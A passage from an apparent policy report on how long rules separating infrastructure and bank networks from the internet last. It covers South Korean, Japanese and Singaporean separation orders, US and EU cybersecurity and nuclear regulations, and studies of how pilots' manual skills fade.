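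There is also no comparison group. A fair test would count the connected stations at the Minnesota victims and at similar utilities that escaped, both before the attacks and two years later. The attackers chose exposed controllers, so the utilities that escaped probably had fewer exposed links to begin with, which would bias the comparison. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups supplied by outside contractors. Comparing attacked and unattacked customers of the same contractor would reduce this bias.

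Among operators, Braham may still be an exception, and so may some French supermarket owners, because exposed refrigeration controllers in France disappeared quickly from scans. The clearest exceptions are the governments of South Korea, Japan and Singapore, which ordered whole sectors to separate their internal networks from the internet, partly in response to attacks, and kept the separation in force for years.

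## Countries that ordered networks to be separated

South Korea ordered network separation for financial firms, Japan for municipalities, and Singapore for public servants and later for public hospitals. They issued these orders between 2013 and 2018, long enough ago to see how well such orders last.

Separating a bank's network from the internet, unlike unplugging a pump, barely changes the software-reachable share. A clerk can still open an account and move money from an office PC, so the ledger remains software-reachable. The rule keeps out people and programs on the internet, including AI services that run on somebody else's servers. These orders are useful evidence of how long organisations will go without connections that they want but the government forbids.

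### South Korea's rule and its first exceptions

In March 2013 a cyberattack paralysed the computers of several South Korean banks and broadcasters. Since September of that year, South Korea's financial firms have had to keep their networks separate from the internet, according to The Korea Times (2024). The separation had to be physical. 전자신문's *[ET시론] AI시대 금융보안 '분리'에서 '책임 있는 연결'로* (2026), an opinion piece that favours relaxing the rule, still calls separation the most intuitive and powerful way to protect internal systems.

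The strict version lasted about nine years. In November 2022 the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the sector's regulator, approved an amendment that eased the rules on cloud computing and network separation from the following year, Asia Business Daily reported. The rules had come under pressure because suppliers increasingly sell software as a subscription service that runs on their own computers and needs an internet connection, rather than as programs that banks install on their own machines. Most generative AI works the same way.

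The Financial Services Commission (FSC) accepted this complaint in *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024). Until then, firms could use cloud software only for certain back-office jobs, such as managing documents and personnel. The roadmap let them apply to use generative AI, and to use cloud software for security and customer management. Permission came through a "regulatory sandbox", in which the regulator suspends a rule for an approved project. In the long run, the FSC wanted firms to assess their own risks and face stricter penalties when their security failed. It planned a separate Digital Financial Security Act to support this, according to Asia Business Daily's *Increased Use of Generative AI in Financial Sector*.

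Twenty months later, on 20 April 2026, the Financial Services Commission began letting firms use cloud software on their internal networks without sandbox approval (*Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service*, 2026). The Financial Security Institute, the sector's security body, must screen each program first, and firms must check their own compliance every six months. The exemption doesn't cover data that identifies customers or describes their credit. Even data with names replaced by codes needs sandbox approval.

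### The argument that AI defence needs outside AI

The April exemption was mainly meant to improve productivity. A month later, the FSC began to argue that separation was also bad for security. Its officials worried that Anthropic's AI model Mythos, and others like it, could help hackers.

The argument is that an AI model can search software for flaws much faster than a person can, so a bank has to find and fix its own flaws sooner than before. The most capable models run on their developers' servers, and a bank with a separated network can't send its code there, while attackers have no such restriction. FSC chairman Lee Eok-won said in July that the old approach of closing networks "can no longer keep pace with evolving AI attacks", The Investor reported.

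To test the idea, the Financial Services Commission (FSC) offered one-year exemptions for AI and cloud tools used in cyber defence. Firms could apply if they had at least 10 trillion won in assets (about $7.4 billion) and 1,000 regular staff, and 49 were eligible, according to the FSC's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026). Ten took part in the first round, which began in June. 도 (2026) reports in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대* that the FSC found the models could analyse millions of lines of code within hours, and that the results didn't depend on the skill of a bank's security staff.

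That result supports the claim that outside AI is useful to defenders, but checking code requires much less connection than abolishing the rule would allow. The model needs access to the code but not to the payment system. A bank could put a copy of its code on a small dedicated network, or run a weaker model on its own servers. The Financial Security Institute also offered to check up to 17 firms that hadn't applied, which suggests that one specialist body could do this work for many banks.

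The regulator's case is stronger for continuous monitoring. Park Min-kyu, a member of parliament from the Democratic Party, argued in October that banks need AI to analyse huge access logs and spot anomalies as they happen. A cloud-based AI would need a constantly open link to do this.

In September the Financial Services Commission widened the scheme by lowering the thresholds to 2 trillion won and 300 staff and admitting large payment companies (*Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies*, 2026). That made 75 firms eligible for 15 places.

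### The breaches of autumn 2026

Shinhan Bank confirmed a data breach on 30 September. From then until 3 November, authorities received reports of 40 incidents at 37 financial companies, including insurers, securities firms and cryptocurrency businesses. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the incidents exposed more than 473,000 records and that thieves took at least 1 billion won (about $737,000).

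Two of the banks that lost data had taken part in the first round of exemptions. Shinhan lost data on about 25,000 customers and Hana on 89. A third participant, Woori, detected attempted attacks but had found no leak by early October. The FSC had planned to announce the second round of firms on 7 October. It put the announcement on hold the day before, according to 박 and 조 (2026), in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절 [AI 해킹 후폭풍]*.

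The exemptions are unlikely to explain the whole wave of incidents. Only ten firms had them, so at least 27 of the 37 companies had incidents without one. *'빗장 풀려다 해킹 폭탄'···금융 망분리 완화 왜 멈춰 섰나* (이, 2026) reports that the breaches at the large banks affected externally connected loan and work-support systems, not the core financial networks. A senior official also said the separation rule had little direct connection with the leaks.

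Supporters of the rule can cite the same fact, since if intruders reached the outer systems and got no further, separation may have stopped them. They want banks to secure neglected websites, such as those that loan agents use, before the rule is relaxed. To settle the question, investigators would have to find out whether the intruders tried to reach the core networks and, if so, what blocked them.

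The short pause ended on 5 November, when Lee announced a task force to plan a phased replacement of the rule by the first quarter of 2027, starting with the firms best able to manage the risks. The temporary exemption for security tools would become permanent. *걸어잠갔던 '금융권 망(網)' 전면 풀린다* (손, 2026) lists the task force's agenda, which includes protection graded by the importance of the data, zero trust, and the liability of chief executives. The FSC proposed follow-up rule changes on 18 November, according to a listing by Korcham, the Korean chamber of commerce.

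An attack on banks in 2013 led the government to separate their networks. A plan to reconnect them followed a wave of attacks on banks in 2026. The 2026 attacks may have made the regulator more cautious about the details, but it still planned to reconnect the networks.

Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, opposes scrapping the rule altogether. He argues that separation has kept intrusions from spreading to critical financial systems and that every new outside connection gives hackers another way in. He wants regulators to apply different degrees of separation to different systems and examine firms' controls instead of setting a deadline. The task force will also consider grading protection by importance, so the dispute is mostly about timing. Hwang wants proof that the replacement works before separation ends, while the regulator thinks waiting is dangerous.

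Firms have been less eager than the regulator. Only 20 of the 49 eligible for the first round applied, Park Min-kyu told the parliamentary hearing covered by 도 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진*. Park blamed the one-year limit, which made it hard to justify the cost of building a new system. Staffing is a more basic problem for smaller firms, as savings banks average about six security staff each. 이 (2026), in *금융권 AI 보안망, 당국에 기대서만은 안 된다*, a commentary on the task force, warns that more outside connections tend to bring more weak points and that small firms lack the specialists and money to protect them.

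By December the plan was narrower than the "full lifting" described in many Korean headlines. According to *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026), the FSC now intends to widen the exceptions and lift the rule only for firms with advanced security, alongside a test programme for financial AI agents. A consultant at an industry conference in November advised banks to plan in steps of three or five years, according to *망분리 완화 앞둔 금융권…제로트러스트 전환·보안 투자 과제* (이, 2026). So some Korean firms could still have separated networks in the early 2030s.

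### Japan's three layers

After a 2015 data breach at the Japan Pension Service, Japan's government told municipalities to divide their networks into three layers. The government was about to start exchanging data under My Number, the national ID system, and municipalities hold much of that data. It wanted to strengthen security at all of them quickly and to the same standard.

The innermost layer holds the systems that use My Number, such as resident records, tax and welfare. The middle layer connects to LGWAN, a closed network that links local governments with each other and with the national government. This layer originally held payroll, accounts and most office work. The outer layer connects to the internet through a shared security gateway.

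In 2020 the interior ministry gave municipalities a choice of models, named after Greek letters. The differences are easiest to see from the desk of a payroll clerk:

| Model | Where the clerk's PC is | Where the payroll system is | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (the original) | Middle layer | Middle layer | Opens payroll directly and sees websites only as a picture sent from another machine |
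| β | Internet layer | Middle layer | Opens websites directly and sees payroll as a picture |
| β′ | Internet layer | Internet layer | Opens both directly |

The My Number layer stays separate in all three. *地方公共団体向けβ'モデル移行に向けた手順書* (2024), a manual from the interior ministry (総務省), requires municipalities that adopt β′ to run software that detects suspicious behaviour on each PC, monitor their logs, undergo outside audits and keep residents' personal data out of the internet layer.

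The ministry wrote the manual because municipalities had said they wanted to move to β′ but didn't know how. That suggests slow uptake almost four years after the option appeared, but it doesn't show how many had moved. Municipalities told the ministry that they lacked staff and feared higher costs. The sample timetable for a municipality with 10,000 employees runs for more than two years.

The manual also tells IT offices to present the move as settled and ask departments only about obstacles, because departments that can choose will mostly want to stay where they are. Earlier cases showed that it is hard to get operators to give up working connections. A working separation is hard to remove for similar reasons, since somebody has to pay for the new design and risk breaking things.

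デジタル庁's *国・地方ネットワークの将来像及び実現シナリオに関する検討会報告書* (2024), a report for Japan's Digital Agency, proposes going further than β′ by replacing physical separation with software barriers around 2030, so that each employee can do everything on one PC. It accepts that physical separation gives strong security but notes that staff constantly have to move data between layers. The 2030 date is partly practical, because the government expects to renew its main networks at about that time.

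デジタル庁's *令和7年度 国・地方ネットワークの将来像の実現に向けた検証事業* (2026) reports on trials in four prefectures and 21 of Japan's roughly 1,700 municipalities. The technology mostly worked. In Yamaguchi prefecture, a single PC could reach systems that the three-layer design had physically separated. This is some evidence that zero trust extends software's reach when an organisation uses it to replace separation.

The trials also showed that the tools meant to stop staff from leaking sensitive data didn't detect it reliably enough. Such a design requires municipalities to know all their own accounts and equipment, and many didn't. They also worried that specialists would be hard to find and that licence fees would rise with inflation or a weaker yen.

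The participants disagreed about whether the My Number systems should join the common network. Some argued that work wouldn't become much easier otherwise, and others wanted the systems to stay separate because the leak detection was unreliable. The city of Kitakyushu kept its old barrier around them even during the trial. The Digital Agency plans to start the transition in the 2030 fiscal year, about 15 years after the original order.

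### Singapore's public servants and hospitals

Around 2016, Singapore's government cut its employees' work computers off from the internet. Anyone who needed the web for work used a separate laptop or a personal device. *Secure Internet Surfing*, a page from the government's technology agency, GovTech, calls this a "last-resort measure", taken because no mature product could protect government data at the time. GovTech says the separation impeded productivity but gives no figure.

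The agency later built a browsing service that lets staff use the web on their work computers again. The service opens each page in an isolated container on a remote machine, so harmful code on the page doesn't run on the employee's computer. Another tool cleans downloaded files before they reach the employee. Staff still have to request approval for the sites they want to use. According to GovTech, this is the current arrangement, and nobody needs a second device.

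Hospitals followed in July 2018, after a cyberattack on SingHealth, one of the country's three public healthcare groups. SingHealth separated its computers from the internet on 20 July, and the other two groups did the same by 23 July. The Ministry of Health's *Temporary Internet Surfacing Separation Implemented At All Public Healthcare Clusters* (2018) warned patients to expect longer waits for consultations and test results, and delays with insurance claims. Staff had been using the internet to read laboratory reports, register births and deaths, refer patients to private doctors and hold video consultations. Hospitals set up shared internet workstations as a stopgap.

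The ministry called the measure temporary but gave no end date. Its statement is more specific about the drawbacks than GovTech's page, but neither includes a measure of the benefit, such as the number of intrusions before and after separation. The benefit is generally hard to measure because it consists of attacks that didn't happen, while drawbacks such as longer waits are visible every day.

### How long the strict rules lasted

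| Who had to separate | Strict rule from | First general loosening | What remained in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean financial firms | September 2013 | 2023 | The rule itself, with exemptions for cloud software and some security tools |
| Japanese municipalities | After November 2015 | 2020 | A separate layer for My Number systems in every model |
| Singaporean public servants | About 2016 | Date not published | Web pages open only in isolated containers |

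The strict Korean rule lasted about nine years and the Japanese one about five. Both governments then kept a weaker version to protect the most sensitive personal data. Korea also moved toward permanent exceptions faster over time. Cloud software went from the 2024 roadmap to a general exemption in 20 months, while AI security tools went from the first temporary exemptions to a plan for permanent ones in five months.

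The governments relaxed their rules because the internet offered more than it had when they wrote them, first in convenience and then, in Korea, in defensive tools. None did so because attacks had become rarer. Singapore could more easily relax its separation once GovTech had a technical substitute.

These are only three cases, all from rich Asian countries with capable governments, and none has a comparison group. Cloud software and AI spread during the same years, so the cases can't show how long a separation rule would last when technology was changing more slowly. The organisations also had to follow the rules, whereas a small American water utility can largely ignore advice.

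### Why power and water controls may differ

Office workers deal with outsiders all day. A hospital needs laboratory results, and a bank needs to reach its customers and suppliers. A pump controller needs only readings from its sensors and an occasional new target from the utility's own staff, so keeping it off the public internet is much less disruptive than disconnecting an office, provided the utility can still use its own radio links or leased lines.

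In August 2018 Singapore's government extended its policy well beyond offices. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Press Statement on the Government Lifting the Pause on New ICT Systems* (2018) instructed 11 critical sectors to remove all connections to unsecured outside networks. Any connection kept for a strong reason had to pass through a one-way gateway, or through a secured gateway if traffic had to flow both ways. Control systems can make better use of one-way gateways, also called data diodes, than banks can. A power station that only needs to send readings to its head office can use one for decades, but a bank can't because most of its business consists of two-way exchanges.

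The argument about AI defence is also weaker for pumps than for banks. Banks change their software constantly, so they need frequent checks. A utility rarely changes a controller's program, and an engineer could carry a copy to an outside AI model on a memory stick. Finding flaws faster also helps less when the controller is too old for its maker to fix. The argument is stronger for watching network traffic in real time, but a data diode is enough for that.

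These differences suggest that a rule keeping control networks off the internet would outlast the Korean banking rule. Such a rule wouldn't necessarily reduce the reachable share, because none of the three governments stopped staff from operating systems over internal networks. A rule that made workers drive to every pump would be much more expensive than anything these countries tried. If Korean banks got their rule loosened so they could use cloud software, utilities would probably fight a rule requiring site visits much harder.

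A shortage of money and staff could lead small utilities either to keep their networks separated or to connect them. The Japanese trials and the Korean savings banks show that replacing a simple barrier with continuous checks takes specialists, and many waterworks have none. Such a utility might keep a crude separation for years because it can't afford anything better. Or it might sign up for a supplier's cloud service because it has nobody to run its own system, which would give the supplier's staff and software access to its pumps.

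## What laws and official guidance require or permit

Almost no law prohibits utilities from connecting a pump or a circuit breaker to a network. Most binding rules govern who may use the connection and how. CI Fortify, the main American initiative of 2026 on cutting connections in an emergency, is voluntary. Regulators have begun to permit kinds of remote operation that older rules did not allow.

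| What the text does | Example | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids a connection | South Korea's separation rule for financial firms | Binding, with growing exceptions |
| Forbids a connection | One-way links at US nuclear plants | Binding through each plant's approved security plan |
| Forbids a connection | Lithuania's ban on remote control by Chinese manufacturers | Binding |
| Requires the ability to cut a connection | US pipeline directives | Binding on the most important operators |
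| Requires the ability to cut a connection | CI Fortify | Advisory |
| Sets conditions on a connection | North American grid standards | Binding |
| Sets conditions on a connection | The EU's NIS2 directive | Binding through national laws |
| Sets conditions on a connection | American zero-trust guidance | Advisory |
| Permits remote operation | US rule for new reactor designs | Final |
| Permits remote operation | US rule for microreactors | Proposed |
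| Permits cloud-based control | New grid standards | Draft |

### CI Fortify

CISA launched CI Fortify on 5 May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA modelled it on Australian advice from the year before, while intelligence agencies were warning that China might sabotage Western infrastructure during an invasion of Taiwan. CISA asks operators to plan for a conflict in which their internet, telephone and supplier connections are unreliable and attackers already have some access to their control networks. In those conditions, an operator should be able to run safely on its own "for weeks to months".

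Planning starts with the customers who can least do without the service, such as military bases. The operator works out how much power or water they need, and then which equipment it must keep running to supply it. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said a power company in trouble can choose to supply one customer over another, but water systems aren't designed to do that. CISA has begun assessing a few operators' ability to run in isolation. Its regional offices, which support this work, had lost many people to layoffs and retirements.

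The American Hospital Association (2026) passed the advice on to hospitals, and WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) passed it on to water utilities. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, confirms that CI Fortify isn't binding. The firm nevertheless expects it to come up in insurance disputes and lawsuits after an incident. The firm has an interest in predicting this because it sells help with such problems, but the prediction is plausible, since a utility that had ignored clear federal advice would be in an awkward position in court.

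Most of the technical detail came on 28 July, when the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a joint guide with CISA, the FBI and other countries' agencies. It distinguishes separation from isolation. A control network is physically separate if it shares no switches, routers or computers with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect it and keep operating. Operators need separation first, because a utility whose office and control traffic pass through the same switch can't shut down one without disturbing the other. Less obvious links also matter, because controllers that get the time from an office server may run normally for a while after disconnection and then fail.

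The guide illustrates isolation with a five-step plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop staff on the company's own premises from reaching them remotely.
3. Cut every link between the control systems and the company's other systems.
4. Cut the less important links between one control network and another.
5. Isolate the control network and other vital systems completely.

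The company decides in advance what will trigger each step. A government warning might trigger the first, and an intruder in the office network the third. Each step gives up some convenience for some protection, so the company doesn't have to choose between normal business and complete isolation. But the agencies insist that every plan make complete isolation possible. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan and testing all vital systems, because a test of just a few can miss a dependency.

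The agencies make an exception for operators with many dispersed sites, which would cover the town with 40 pumping stations, because physically isolating each site may not be feasible. A company with its own fibre-optic cable can reserve a pair of fibres for control traffic. Others have to use a telephone or mobile carrier, which they should treat as potentially hostile. They should encrypt the traffic with dedicated devices instead of relying on the controllers' built-in encryption. For these operators, strong encryption over a shared link counts as effective isolation, even though every station is still connected.

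The guide also lists risks of isolation. Isolated systems miss security patches and are harder to monitor from outside. Staff have to carry data in on removable media, which may be infected, and the machines that check those media may not be getting updates either. Data diodes can let some information out, but a badly installed one can disrupt operations by blocking replies that some equipment expects.

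Isolation may also come too late. In *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers often get in through trusted connections well before anyone responds, so isolation isn't enough without controls inside the network. Xage sells such controls, but CISA's planning assumption supports his point. Cutting the link stops an intruder from sending new commands but doesn't remove code the intruder has already planted.

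### Effect on everyday reach

A transmission company that fully complies with CI Fortify has a plan, some extra switches and staff who know which cables to unplug. On an ordinary day, though, all its normal links are in use, so software can reach the same share of its infrastructure as before.

The share may not fall much during isolation either. After step five, staff in the control room can still open a breaker 50 miles away over the company's own fibre, so the breaker is still software-reachable. Isolation cuts the control network off from other networks, so far fewer people and programs can get in. Even if isolated equipment counted as unreachable, a company that ran two one-day tests a year would lower its annual average share by only about half of one percent.

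The guidance could have some indirect effects. The agencies tell operators to record every connection to their vital systems, and an operator that does this will probably find a few that nobody needs. Removing them would slightly raise *q*, the rate of lasting disconnection. But a manager who knows the company can cut a link within minutes may be more willing to install one. Neither effect is likely to be large. CISA (2026) calls physical isolation the most "risk-effective" solution but recommends it for a crisis, not for everyday operation.

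The directives that the Transportation Security Administration issued after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown impose a binding duty of this kind on the most important American pipeline operators. The directives are temporary, but the agency has repeatedly renewed them, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule. The agency issued similar directives for major railways in 2022.

### Conditions on grid connections

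The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC makes them enforceable in the United States. The standards rate control systems as low, medium or high impact, according to how much damage their loss could do. Remote users of higher-impact systems must connect through a jump host with multi-factor login. Operators must also be able to cut off a supplier's active remote session. This requirement is binding but narrower than what CI Fortify recommends.

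Most grid control systems are in the low-impact class, which has fewer requirements. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved tighter rules for them. Operators will have to verify remote users' identities, protect login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic to and from sites with outside connections. The concern is that an attacker could hit many minor sites at once, as happened to Minnesota's water systems a few months after the order.

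Two members of the public objected that the new standard makes operators detect intruders without making them respond quickly. One of them, Michael Ravnitzky, wanted FERC to require operators to divide their networks or use an equivalent protection. FERC declined, noting that operators must already have incident-response plans and that NERC was working on better guidance.

These rules will take almost seven years to go from recommendation to requirement, and utilities can connect a lot of equipment in that time. NERC's review recommended the changes in October 2022, and FERC approved them in March 2026. They become mandatory on 1 July 2029, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance. The detection requirement applies only to sites with certain types of outside connection, so it gives owners a small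 reason not to connect their other sites.

Other changes to the grid standards make new technology easier to use. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), issued on 19 March, approved 11 revised standards on virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several simulated computers. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that the older standards largely assumed separate physical devices inside a protected perimeter. The revised standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028.

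Cloud computing fits the old standards even less well. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* argues that utilities can't run medium- and high-impact control systems in the cloud, although no requirement specifically forbids it. The standards require a utility to identify and protect particular devices. A utility that uses a cloud service may never know which machines run it, and would therefore struggle to prove compliance.

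In *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* (2026), Lew Folkerth, who is helping to draft new standards, describes some small companies that run the control centres for their power plants in the cloud. When such a company grows past 1,500 MW, its control centre moves from low to medium impact. Under the existing standards, the company would have to bring its control centre back onto its own computers or stop growing, but its power plants would be software-reachable either way.

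The drafting team first tried to fit cloud services into the existing standards, but decided in August 2025 that this required too many changes. It is now writing a parallel "100-series" that would allow cloud use without requiring it. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes the new series as more flexible and better suited to outside suppliers. A utility could choose between the two sets for each system, for example keeping its main control system under the old standards and moving its database of past readings to the cloud under the new ones. Folkerth gives reasons similar to those of the Korean bank regulator, namely that security tools that run on a company's own computers are becoming less capable and more expensive than cloud versions.

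About 85 companies commented on the idea, mostly favourably. According to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a paper from a compliance-training company, no part of the series had been adopted by August 2026, and the formal vote was expected later that year. Given how long NERC's other recent standards took, utilities could easily have to wait until 2030 before they can rely on the new ones. The new standards would add cloud providers to the parties with access to grid controls, but they would raise the software-reachable share only if cheaper services led utilities to connect more equipment.

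### Conditions under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers energy, transport, banking, health and water, among other sectors. It requires organisations to take security measures in proportion to their risks, including backups, access control, checks on suppliers and, where appropriate, multi-factor login. The maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 doesn't require waterworks to disconnect their pumps from computer networks. It also excludes most organisations with fewer than 50 staff, including many small waterworks.

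NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws. EU countries had until October 2024 to pass them, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify compliance. For most operators, NIS2 probably makes each connection somewhat more expensive and a lot safer, as a zero-trust gateway does.

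### One-way links at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants face stricter limits. A federal regulation requires them to protect their safety, security and emergency systems from cyberattack, but it doesn't prescribe a network design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an acceptable design in Regulatory Guide 5.71, in which the most important systems sit in the innermost layers of the network and data can only flow outwards, typically through a one-way link called a data diode. The guide is advisory, but a plant must follow its security plan once the NRC has approved it, so any one-way link in the plan becomes binding.

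Engineers at head office can therefore read a reactor's temperature but can't move its control rods. This is the clearest case of a binding rule that prevents software from controlling equipment.

On 26 June, the NRC proposed a rewrite of its security rules, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), in response to a presidential order to make the agency more efficient. The NRC said it would replace several detailed instructions with requirements based on performance and risk. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists a new draft of Guide 5.71 among the supporting documents. Because the one-way design comes from the guide and the plants' own plans, the NRC could relax it without changing the basic duty to protect the plant. A change would matter most for new reactors, since existing plants have little reason to replace a diode that works.

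### Limits on particular suppliers

Some governments worry more about who has access to equipment than about whether it is connected. In November 2024, Lithuania passed a law that bans remote control of solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kW by manufacturers from countries it considers a threat, including China. The law has applied to new sites since May 2025, and existing sites had until May 2026 to comply. Owners can keep Chinese equipment if they block the manufacturer's access.

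A 5 MW solar park might take commands from four parties: its owner, the grid operator, the company that sells its power, and the Chinese manufacturer of its inverters. The law cuts off the manufacturer. The park is as reachable by software as before, because the other three can still send commands, but Lithuania is considerably safer if the manufacturer had similar access to hundreds of other parks. Software reach would fall only where the manufacturer's service was the only means of remote control and the owner didn't replace it. That is more likely with household rooftop solar, which the law doesn't cover.

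In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader approach in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The revision would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers across critical sectors and would require mobile networks to remove those suppliers' equipment. The EU's earlier advice on 5G networks left such decisions to national governments. Like the American advice to replace unsupported controllers, forced removal would speed up replacement, so it could slightly raise the reachable share in sectors that still have old, unconnected equipment.

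In North America, NERC has taken the milder step of issuing an alert on remote access from other countries. It cited the alert when it told FERC that a further study of threats to low-impact systems was unnecessary.

### Permission to operate from elsewhere

In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new types of reactor. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* lists graded security requirements among the rule's features. PolicyRisk's summary, *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, says the rule also allows smaller crews and remote operation.

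Part 53 also permits a reactor to change its output automatically in response to outside signals, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. The older rules don't allow this. Under Part 53, the plant's operator has to show that following demand won't endanger the reactor. A grid operator's computer could then influence the reactor's output without anyone at the plant touching the controls. A strictly one-way link out of the plant would prevent this.

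A second proposal, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), goes further. Published on 1 May and known as Part 57, it covers very small reactors. The NRC says applicants could include features that let a reactor run by itself or under control from another site. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine. Many of these reactors rely on gravity and natural convection for cooling, so they need little or no operator action when something goes wrong.

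Part 57 seems to have still been a proposal in late October. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that on 22 October the NRC called a different rule, on data from demonstration projects, the first major change to reactor regulations since the president ordered faster reviews. That description was loose, since Part 53 was already final, but it would be odder still if Part 57 had been final too. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that the NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation in particular, so those provisions could change.

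A remotely operated reactor must accept commands from off site, which rules out a purely one-way link. A reactor that runs itself could send its readings out through a data diode and accept no outside commands. Owners will probably want some remote control anyway, if only to avoid sending someone to a distant mine to restart a reactor. Since nearly all microreactors will be new, the choice is a matter of *p*, the fraction of new equipment that is connected, rather than of upgrades to old plants.

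Some airports' traffic is now controlled remotely, with cameras and microphones at the airfield replacing the view from the tower. Controllers in the Swedish city of Sundsvall have handled traffic at Örnsköldsvik airport since 2015, and London City Airport's controllers have worked from a centre in Hampshire since 2021. The United States has been slower to approve remote control. A trial at Leesburg, Virginia, ended in 2023 without federal certification, and Congress told the aviation regulator the following year to keep working on approvals. Remote control makes the task software-reachable, as it does for port cranes. It also makes the airport more dependent on the network, since the airport needs a backup or has to stop flights when the link fails.

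### The strictest rule in each sector

The table covers the United States and the EU, plus South Korea for finance. In 2018, Singapore instructed 11 critical sectors to remove unsecured outside connections, a stricter requirement than most of those in the table.

| Sector | Strictest current rule | Force | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | NERC standards for medium- and high-impact systems | Binding | Restricts access and in practice keeps control systems out of the cloud; drafts would permit cloud use |
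| Nuclear | One-way links in plants' security plans | Binding | Holds down remote control at existing plants; new reactor rules push it up |
| Water | NIS2, for larger utilities; US law requires only assessments and plans | Binding through national laws | Makes connections safer, with little effect on reach |
| Pipelines | US directives on isolating control systems | Binding on the most important operators; temporary | Improves isolation capability, with little effect on reach |
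| Finance | South Korea's separation rule | Binding | Keeps internet users and outside AI away from internal systems; loosening |
| Health | NIS2, for larger hospitals | Binding through national laws | Makes connections safer, with little effect on reach |
| Transport | US railway directives, similar to those for pipelines | Binding on major railways; temporary | Improves isolation capability; approvals for remote towers push reach up |

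## Whether manual fallback works and what it changes

An operator that cuts its links in an emergency needs some way to keep the service going. People call this manual fallback, a term that can mean a hand-operated control, a crew trained to use it, or a separate way of delivering the service without the software.

A pumping station can be run by hand using a switch on the cabinet, typically marked hand, off and automatic. While the switch is set to "hand", the controller can't stop the pump. The switch only helps if a crew can get to the station and knows what the rest of the sewer network is doing. If the pump is broken, the town can send tanker trucks to empty the well, which doesn't require the station to work. Similarly, cash can replace card payments when they fail, and paper forms can replace a hospital's records system.

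Manual fallback makes infrastructure less dependent on software, but the share that software can reach stays the same unless the owner also removes the software's access, for example by replacing a networked controller with plain float switches.

### What pilots forget

The best evidence on fading skills comes from aviation, because airline pilots rely heavily on automation and researchers can test them safely in simulators. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. Each flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing at several levels of automation.

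The 16 pilots could still steer by hand. During the arrival they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 2% of the time with the autopilot on and 10% of the time with it off, but the difference isn't statistically significant in a sample this small. Only two of them practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer turned off.

The pilots did much worse when the researchers took away the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and selects the next leg of the route. All had once trained to navigate by radio beacons and charts, but none still practised it. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all of them could still tune the radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were in the procedure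 and what came next.

The researchers also fed the pilots false airspeed readings. All 16 noticed that something was wrong, but 15 of them followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

Without earlier scores or a comparison group, the experiment can't show how much of this came from lost skill and how much from a hard test. The airport was unfamiliar, and the copilot had instructions not to point out problems. Researchers in a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe measured skill loss directly. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots retained their steering skills well, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly. But *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots flying a manual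 approach, concludes that automation erodes fine-motor skills too.

Turning a pump's switch to "hand" is easier than steering an aircraft, and a worker will probably remember how to do it after years without practice. Deciding which of 40 stations will overflow first, or noticing that a gauge is wrong, is harder. The pilot studies suggest that such skills fade sooner, and a central control screen normally does this work for the crew. Staying attentive may help preserve them. In the 747 study, pilots made more navigation errors the more their thoughts wandered, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation between them.

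### Hospitals on paper

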